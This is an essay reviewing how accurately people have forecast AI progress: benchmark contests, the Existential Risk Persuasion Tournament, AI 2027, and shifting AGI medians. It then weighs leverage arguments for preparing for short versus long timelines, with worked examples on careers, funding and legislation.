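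Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt chose a more precise definition so that people could later judge whether the prediction had come true, and gave it about a 6% chance.

### Forecasts that were too late

Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised contests to forecast benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues report that progress on some benchmarks, including the mathematics test MATH, was so fast that the results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and were still doing so in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers had become better calibrated. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd did best.

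The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament found the same pattern. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions, of which 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that followed:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
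|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the probability of all four would be the product of the figures in each column, and the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who was wrong about that would have been wrong on every row, so the four rows count for much less than four separate tests.

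The experts' advantage on AI may come partly from general optimism about their own fields. They also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where both groups were far too optimistic. For example, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate on short-run questions.

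A broader assessment comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of progress with Todd's own forecasts and other people's:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
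| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | apparently September 2026 |

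The last row has the largest error. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Less than two years later, AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because Todd expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

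Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

Some sceptics' predictions have also failed. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checks the AI critic's November 2024 claim that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. In 2022, Luu also found that the futurists whose predictions he reviewed had generally been wrong.

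AI's skill at forecasting has been hard to predict. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that one of the main comparisons uses superforecasters' answers from July 2024, when they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. This weakens the claim that AI has overtaken the best human teams, but Cowen's guess still looks much more accurate than Silver's.

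### Why Todd's forecasts were too slow

Todd names two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also treated equal percentage-point gains as equal progress. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

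Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on the curve chosen to extend the trend. The best score rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to about 41% at the end of 2025. A straight line through those points reaches 70% by September 2026. On an S-shaped curve, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones grows by the same factor each year. That ratio grew 34-fold in 2025, and nine more months at that rate would bring the score to 91%, close to the actual 94%.

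That success is partly due to hindsight, however. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, which may be a better starting point than 2%. Starting from 24%, the same curve reaches only 55% by September 2026. A forecaster at the end of 2025 would have had good reasons to choose either starting point.

### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it describes events in detail and gives numbers for many of them. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. At 75%, events that the scenario places 12 months apart would happen 16 months apart.

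The estimate depends on how the graders combine the predictions. In February, averaging within each category before combining the categories gave 58% to 66%, while the average of individual predictions was 75% and their median was 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. The August grading dropped some older predictions, so the rise from February is not due only to faster progress.

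The average also hides errors in both directions. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's revenue then at about $65 billion. Its leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the gap between the top American companies at the end of 2025 was at most about two months. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power, but there is no sign that this has happened. The authors consider their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase.

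This is a good record for a scenario that many people dismissed as extreme. But the people who wrote it also graded it, and the events that made it famous are set in 2027. Its success so far shows that they understood how AI products, revenue and coding tools were developing, but it does not test their claim that automated research leads to superintelligence within a year.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written by an outsider, grades the eight main predictions of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It counts three as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

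### Forecasts that held

Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. In March 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Both people who expected weak AI and people who expected powerful AI to spread slowly could have made this forecast, so its success is not evidence for one view over the other.

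An earlier survey was also fairly accurate. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed AI researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall. By then, AI could write school essays but could not yet fold laundry or beat people at Angry Birds. The researchers had chosen the milestones before anyone knew which would be surprising, so the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that experts always underestimate AI progress.

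Forecasts for 2025 were mostly close on benchmarks and worse on effects in the world. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals who expected AI to progress quickly:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
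| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's baseline for revenue was out of date, at $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct baseline would have given only $19 billion.

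Simple methods have done well too. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions suited simple methods, because many concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Still, anyone who predicts a break in a trend over the next year or two should be able to explain why their judgement is better than extending the trend.

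### Whether accuracy on benchmarks carries over

People who forecast benchmarks well may have no special insight into when AI will transform the world. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland, for example, could expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by years about AGI, because Erdil thinks benchmarks leave out more of what human work requires than Lifland does. If two forecasters both expect a FrontierMath score of around 40%, a result of 41% gives no reason to prefer either one's timeline.

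In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. A good short-run record is a reason to take someone seriously, but so far it has not helped us decide whose long-run view to prefer.

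Forecasts of revenue and public concern were wrong in opposite directions, so we can't fix forecasts of real-world effects by making them all larger or all smaller. Dwarkesh Patel summarized 2025 by saying that models became more impressive as quickly as people with short timelines expected, but more useful only as quickly as people with long timelines expected. Revenue is the main exception, since it grew faster than even most enthusiasts expected. Forecasts about research speed and the automation of whole jobs would show which group is right, but few of them have been resolved yet.

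### Why the record is thinner than it looks

Many of the forecasts can be right or wrong for the same reason. A model that gets better at mathematics and programming scores higher on a dozen benchmarks and helps its developer earn more, so a person who correctly guesses the general pace of progress can be right about all of them. Pooling forecasts has the same weakness, because a median cancels out errors that differ between people but not a mistake that most of them make.

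People also choose which forecasts to examine after they know what happened. A writer who wants to show that AI is overhyped can start with Hinton, and one who wants to show the opposite can start with the 2054 forecast for mathematics. Even questions set in advance are selected, because the people who write them prefer benchmarks on which they expect scores to change soon. A task on which AI makes no progress for ten years rarely becomes a popular benchmark.

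Simple tallies can also mislead. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Readers can't tell from this 48% hit rate whether the forecasts were overconfident unless the report also gave a probability for each one.

When forecasters gave ranges, these were often too narrow. Three of Todd's formal forecasts had ranges that contained the result, and two were much too slow. This alone is weak evidence. If these were well-calibrated 80% ranges and the questions were independent, there would still be a 26% chance of at least two misses in five. But the results in Steinhardt's contests also fell far outside what most forecasters thought likely, and the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the project inferred from METR's report in November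 2026.

The 2022 tournament also included a harder test of forecasters' accuracy, which is still unresolved. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 90% range of 2035 to 2120 for a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test under hostile questioning, along with three other tests. That implies only about a 5% chance of such a system before 2035, while the experts' range began in 2029.

### Medians that swing back and forth

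Forecasts of AGI itself can't be scored yet, but we can see how stable they are. The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, using AGI to mean top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
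| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved more than three years later between January 2025 and January 2026, then about a year and a half earlier over the next three months. By November, Kokotajlo and Lifland both gave AGI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's median had already moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

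Many others changed direction at similar times. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Early that year, new reasoning models had raised expectations. People then found that training on mathematics and code had not made the models much better at messier tasks, such as booking a flight. They also learned that much of the improvement came from letting models think for longer, and that companies could not keep increasing thinking time at the same rate. In February 2026, new coding models reversed opinion again. 80,000 Hours thinks both swings probably went too far, and points out that measured progress had been much steadier than opinion.

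Some of the movement is harmless. If AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median is always about six and a half years away, so the median date moves one year later with each year that passes without AGI. That could account for 12 of the 28 months by which the Metaculus median moved later. Part of the change in Lifland's median in July 2025 came from his team correcting errors in its model, not from news about AI.

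Medians also make small changes of mind look large. If a forecaster gives 4% to each year around the median, moving eight percentage points of probability from before the median to well after it delays the median by two years. The chance of AGI by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, is a better guide to how much a view has changed.

Such a probability should swing only so much. Rational forecasters can't predict which way their next revision will go, or they would make it now. So if someone starts at 50%, the squares of all their later changes should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known. Going from 40% to 60% and back adds 0.08, so three round trips add 0.24. Anyone whose total is regularly above 0.25 is probably reacting too strongly to each new model. Published medians alone are not enough to run this check.

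### How far to correct for past errors

Most recent forecasts underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, so it makes sense to move AGI dates earlier when the forecasters still use the methods that failed. Others have already corrected their mistakes. Todd changed method by the end of 2025 and says later forecasts were more accurate. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates much earlier this year, partly because progress surprised them, so moving those dates even earlier for that reason would count the same surprise twice.

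The correction also depends on what caused the error. Many forecasters underestimated progress because they gave too much weight to the trend before 2024. If progress slowed, the same habit would lead them to overestimate it, because they would give too much weight to the rapid growth of 2024 to 2026.

For company leaders the adjustment goes the other way, and Todd's rule multiplies their stated times by one to three. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis estimated that AGI was two to three years away, which the rule turns into a range from late 2028 to late 2035. But the rule is based on short-run claims about products and benchmarks, and no one has been able to test it on a forecast of AGI. Hassabis has at least been consistent. In January 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030, and his latest estimate falls within that range.

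## The case for preparing for short timelines

The record of past forecasts doesn't settle whether AGI will come early or late, and people have to choose jobs, fund projects and write laws before they find out. Many people who work on AI risk think it's a mistake to plan only for the most likely date, because a given amount of effort may do more good if AGI arrives soon. A timeline's leverage is the good that a unit of effort does if that timeline turns out to be true. If short timelines have more leverage, they deserve more effort than their probability alone would justify.

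### Probability times leverage

Suppose a timeline has probability *p* and leverage *L*. An hour of work that helps only on that timeline is worth *p* × *L* on average, so the next hour should go wherever this product is highest. If short timelines have *k* times the leverage of long ones, the next hour should go to them whenever their probability is above 1/(1 + *k*). The threshold is 25% for three times the leverage and 9% for ten times. Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, so he should focus on that possibility only if it has more than four times the leverage of the alternatives.

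An extra unit of work on a problem adds less when other people do more. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a Future of Humanity Institute report, models this formally. If nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of research or ten thousand, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of total effort *r*, so one more unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*. The total includes the work other people will do before the deadline, so it is usually larger when the deadline is later.

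For work on early arrival (E) compared with work on late arrival (L), this gives

relative value = (*p*ᴱ/*p*ᴸ) × (*n*ᴱ/*n*ᴸ) × (*r*ᴸ/*r*ᴱ),

where *n* measures how relevant today's work will still be when AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to estimate the three ratios, counting anything within 20 years as early. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought late arrival between four and five times as likely, yet by their own estimates an extra hour on early arrival was worth three times as much.

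The result depends heavily on whose estimates are used. Estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. The product of all the ratios ranges from 0.12, using the lowest answer to each question, to 153, using the highest. Cotton-Barratt concludes only that the two kinds of work are probably of similar value, and that early arrival may be getting too little attention.

The model also implies a limit to how much people should favor short timelines. If today's work is equally relevant to both scenarios, total effort should ideally match probability, so a scenario with a 20% chance should get 20% of the effort. If it is getting only 5%, one more person should work on it, but that advantage disappears once enough others join to bring its share to 20%.

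### Why effort may do more good if AI comes soon

Few people are prepared for short timelines. Multiplier cites Ryan Greenblatt's argument that longer timelines give world leaders and many others time to start working on the problem, and existing projects time to produce results. It also cites his point that work for the near future is easier to target. If AI arrives within two years, we probably know which companies will build it, roughly what methods they will use and which politicians will be in office.

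Preparing for AI too early is also an easier mistake to correct than preparing too late, as Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on*. People who prepare for early arrival and are wrong have time to make a new plan, while those who wrongly expect late arrival may not. Much of the early work would also stay useful if timelines turned out to be long. Even the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), accept that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that could later turn to other problems.

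Early arrival may also be more dangerous, because there would be less time to make AI safe. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI arrives soon, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it does and 5% if it arrives later. Early arrival then accounts for 5 of the 8.75 percentage points of total risk, or 57%, even though it is less likely than late arrival.

But a larger risk is not always easier to reduce. Delaney refers to a model in which the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so effort matters most when the outcome is in doubt. If a little extra effort changes the odds of success by a fixed factor, it changes a success probability *s* in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*). That product is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely, but about 0.05 when the chance of success is 95% or 5%. On this model, people who think AI is fairly safe by default should concentrate on short timelines,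 where things might go wrong, while people who think early arrival almost certainly means disaster should concentrate on longer timelines, where there is still a reasonable chance of success.

### The growth of AI's cognitive labour

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a different reason to start early: there may be very little time to react once AI can do research. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many copies each year. By comparison, human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

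At first this enormous difference is barely noticeable, because AI contributes so little. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do. If its contribution grows 25-fold a year, it will match the human contribution in about 17 months and be about 25 times as large a year later. Even at fivefold a year, the growth rate in the conservative scenario, AI would go from 1% to parity in just under three years.

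MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask how much research it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work, they calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. If it grew fivefold every year, it would increase ten-million-fold. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments take time and laboratories need equipment, and the conservative scenario still easily exceeds it.

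The estimate for cheaper AI may be too high, since *The Price of Progress* attributed only about a threefold improvement a year to algorithms. With that figure, AI labour would grow 7.5-fold a year, still far faster than human labour. A more serious objection is that extra copies of an AI system add little if some essential part of research still needs people, as Kwa's model assumes. The argument also doesn't establish when AI will match human researchers, though MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades. The argument is a reason to prepare before then, whenever that is, but it makes short timelines urgent only for people who already consider them plausible.

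Human institutions would not speed up to match. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. If events had moved ten times as fast, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

Some problems may need work before superintelligence arrives, which weakens the argument that a safe superintelligence can solve the remaining problems for us and that nothing else matters if it isn't safe. A group of people might use AI to seize power before anyone has a superintelligence to consult. Treaties, elections and training also take years, and better advice would not necessarily make them much quicker. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. They see little point in searching for new drugs by hand just before AI transforms drug discovery, and they would mostly leave the dangers of nanotechnology until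 later.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of getting everything. They could agree now to share, but a country that had already won would have no reason to.

### A worked example

Multiplier quantifies the leverage argument. It starts from a distribution over when the most important decisions about AI will be made, rather than when a particular capability will arrive. The two distributions differ because important decisions can come before or after a capability milestone. Greenblatt, for example, gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028, but expects only 15% of what matters to be decided before 2029.

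Multiplier then gives work that pays off before 2029 three times the weight of work that pays off between 2029 and 2036, and gives work that pays off later a third of that weight:

| Period | Share of decision importance | Weight | Share × weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

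Each figure in the last column is a product divided by the products' total, 103.3. Dividing each weighted share by its weight gives 14.7, 24, 19 and 39, which add up to 96.7. Rescaling these to 100% recovers the original shares of 15%, 25%, 20% and 40%. With equal weights, the period after 2036 goes from least important to most important.

| Weights, in order of period | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
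|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 1/3, 1, 1, 3 | 3% | 15% | 12% | 71% |

The years before 2029 take priority over those after 2036 only if they are weighted more than 2.7 times as heavily (40/15). Multiplier's weights differ by a factor of nine, which leaves some room for error. But those weights come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey at the funder Coefficient Giving, and Multiplier says they may be "totally wrong".

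One example is someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more valuable until 2036 and make no difference after that. If this person plans for a single date, the end of 2033, the two options are equal, because seven years of work without the degree are worth the same as five years at 1.4 times the value.

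With Greenblatt's unweighted shares, getting the degree first is slightly better than starting work now. Starting now captures 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of decision importance, while studying first captures 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the weights, starting now is clearly better, at 90 points to 63. The degree would have to double the value of each later year to break even.

This decision depends much more on the weights than the ranking of periods does. Starting work now is better than doing the degree if work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. Starting now is therefore the better choice for anyone who finds even a small leverage advantage plausible, unless the degree would help them by much more than 40%.

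### Why later arrival may offer more leverage

MacAskill and Taylor think people who stress neglect and danger overlook what can be built up over a longer period. Researchers can train other researchers, donors can invest their money, and everyone can learn which problems matter. They report that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035.

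Growth in a field doesn't automatically favour work on late arrival, because a larger field also leaves less for each person to add. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, the two effects cancel. If extra work today makes a field 1% larger, and the field then grows at the same rate as before, it will still be 1% larger at the deadline. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so early arrival loses its tenfold advantage. The probability ratio of 0.22 is then multiplied only by three, because work on early arrival had received a third as much effort so far. The result is 0.66, so in this model work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable.

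The answer probably lies between the two models and depends on the type of work. The case for preparing for early arrival is stronger for work that adds little to future effort, such as fixing a security flaw at an AI company, than for teaching students or founding an institute, which leads to more work later.

MacAskill and Taylor point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise be good, which most discussions of leverage leave out. For each timeline, they estimated how likely humanity is to reach a nearly ideal future if there is no AI takeover. They did this by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of reflection and cooperation.

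| AI research fully automated by the end of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's estimate | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill's estimate | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both think 2035 would be a better time for AI to arrive than 2027 or 2045. If it comes in 2027, they worry more that a few people will seize power during a very rapid takeoff. If it comes in 2045, they think China is more likely to lead, which they expect would concentrate power further. By these estimates, people should focus on 2027 if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% (Taylor) or 54% (MacAskill) more than in 2035. Someone who could reduce it three times as much in 2027 as in 2035 would have about twice the leverage by focusing on 2027.

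The estimates are very rough. Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to nearly 0.16, not 0.14, and both authors say that on another day they might have rated the short timeline highest. Their numbers differ by a factor of three to five, though only the ratios between dates matter here. The method is the useful part, because it shows that a high chance of reducing one risk can be worth less if other problems would spoil the outcome anyway.

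The advice depends on what people can contribute. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines if they want to prevent an AI takeover. Donors should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because there is no good way to spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. With a longer timeline, they might also pay for large amounts of AI labour for safety research.

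People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover, for example by preventing coups, should tentatively plan for 2045. Their work matters only if AI doesn't take over, and MacAskill and Taylor think takeover is less likely on longer timelines. If the risk of takeover were 30% on a short timeline and 10% on a long one, the same improvement would be worth about 1.3 times as much (0.9/0.7) on the long one. One reason to focus on short timelines instead is that people in AI safety now have unusually good access to the leading companies, which they could lose if governments took those companies over or the lead moved to China.

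### Hedging without betting on one date

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should plan around only a short timeline or only a long one. Experts disagree too much to justify a narrow forecast, and most of them give wide probability distributions themselves. A government that picks the late date it prefers is like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts say it also might plausibly not erupt.

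Ord supports hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for the early arrival of transformative AI than its probability suggests. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should do much more of it. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk are already hedging strongly, and may even be betting that AI will come soon. According to Multiplier, the field's current mix is not far from the paper's own weighted shares. Both therefore place the largest gap outside the field, so they agree more than their emphasis suggests.

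A long wait would change which plans make sense. By 2035 the United States will have held at least two more presidential elections, different companies may lead, and China may make its own advanced chips. There were no large language models nine years before Ord made his argument. Ord concludes that people should be less attached to plans that depend on today's leaders and technology, and more willing to consider ideas that are politically impossible now.

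He also defends projects that take years to pay off. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving by then, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. He once thought there might not be time for *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, but he still meets people who work on those threats because they read it. Giving What We Can, the charity pledge organisation he founded with MacAskill in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members.

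The one-fifth reduction ignores differences in leverage, as Ord acknowledges. If the next five years had three times the leverage of later ones, they would account for 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%, of what someone could achieve. A book would then keep 57% of its value relative to work that helps on every timeline, and would have to be about 1.75 times as good to be worth writing. This standard is demanding but possible to meet, since a person's best option is often several times as good as the next best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

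Delaney suggests the simpler compromise of planning for the 30th percentile of one's distribution instead of the median. In Greenblatt's forecast, which has its 25% point in September 2028 and its median in March 2031, that would be around March 2029. This is a rough guide for one person, but a whole field that followed it would neglect every other date.

### The cost of a false alarm

A reasonable warning can still be a false alarm. If people prepare whenever there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive early, and their probabilities are well calibrated, they will prepare unnecessarily four times out of five. Preparing is still worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than five times the burden of preparing. But after seeing several false alarms, the public may ignore a warning that turns out to be right.

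Ord expects people who warn about AI to lose some credibility in 2027, because many readers took *AI 2027* for a firm prediction. If the year passes quietly, those readers may dismiss everyone who gave warnings, leaving them with less influence if transformative AI arrives in the 2030s. Cotton-Barratt saw the same danger in 2015, and also noticed that the prospect of looking wrong can discourage people from preparing at all. A 1% risk that doesn't materialise often looks in hindsight as if it had always been zero, and few people want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time.

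Forecasters can publish the whole distribution, including the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive within a decade. This helps careful readers, but journalists and politicians will still remember a single year. Ord therefore advises against saying things that will discredit the speaker if AI comes late. Staying silent also does harm, because governments need years to respond and can't prepare for a risk nobody has explained to them.

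False alarms also harm the people who act on them. A student who gives up a doctorate to do short-term work may later lack the expertise needed in the 2030s. Measures that slow AI delay its benefits as well as its risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports slower progress but mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

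The precautions that require the least sacrifice are those worth taking on any timeline. Better protection for model weights, for example, is already useful against theft. An emergency halt to AI development would require far more sacrifice, so justifying it takes either a higher probability of imminent danger or a larger expected benefit.

### Which choices depend on the timeline

Many decisions are the same on every plausible timeline. Delaney thinks work on American government policy is valuable on nearly all of them. The choices below depend more on the date:

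| Choice | Better if AI comes soon | Better if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Career | Use existing skills in an AI company or government now | Take a degree, change field or work up to a senior post |
| Research | Make detailed plans that use today's safety methods | Do foundational research or start a new field |
| Recruitment | Find experienced people who can begin at once | Reach school and university students |
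| Politics | Advise people who already hold power | Support candidates for junior offices, who may rise later |
| International work | Deal with the current leading companies and governments | Build up AI safety research in China |

Two people with the same forecast can reasonably make different choices. An engineer at a leading AI company has far more influence over events in 2027 than a 16-year-old does, but the 16-year-old has more time to gain skills for 2040. The best response to a wide range of possible dates is therefore for different people to specialise in different ones. Funders are better placed than individuals to check whether any date is being neglected.

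If timelines are short, the value of a long research programme depends on how soon it produces useful results. A ten-year programme that produces them only at the end is worth little if transformative AI arrives in three years, but one that produces something useful every year loses much less. Researchers who are unsure about timelines can start with the parts that would be useful even if the rest were never finished.

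Legislation takes years, and its supporters can't easily speed it up. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and one more to come into force. If work on it starts in December 2026, it takes effect in December 2029, by which time Greenblatt's forecast implies about a 37% chance that AI research is already fully automated. Waiting two years for clearer evidence would move the date to December 2031 and raise that chance above 50%. Legislators who want a better-than-even chance of being in time therefore have to start while early automation still seems uncertain.

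### Acting on observed capabilities

Legislators and companies can avoid part of the disagreement about timelines by tying a rule to what AI can do rather than a date. A rule might require stronger security once AI can do most of a company's research without help. Someone who expects that in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2045 can both support the rule now, because the second person thinks it will cost almost nothing for years.

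*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would partly work this way. Companies would assess risks whenever they started training or using a new frontier model, and licensed testers and evaluators inside the companies would check their work. Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Such rules work only if people can tell when AI has reached the threshold. METR, for example, thought Anthropic might already have crossed its warning threshold for automated research, although the company said it had not. Lifland expects such disputes to be unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he supports giving governments the power to block models, but prefers limiting the compute companies use for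 AI research.

A trigger must also leave enough time to act. If a company needs six months to improve its security, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, AI's time horizon will be about three times as long by the time the company finishes. The threshold should therefore be well below the level of ability that people fear. A lower threshold makes false alarms more likely, so capability triggers reduce the timing problem but don't remove it.

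### What Anthropic's six-week delay achieves

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

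Lifland's team estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the pause, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the pause, so the next training run will start from a better position. Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also wondered whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks on other stages of training anyway.

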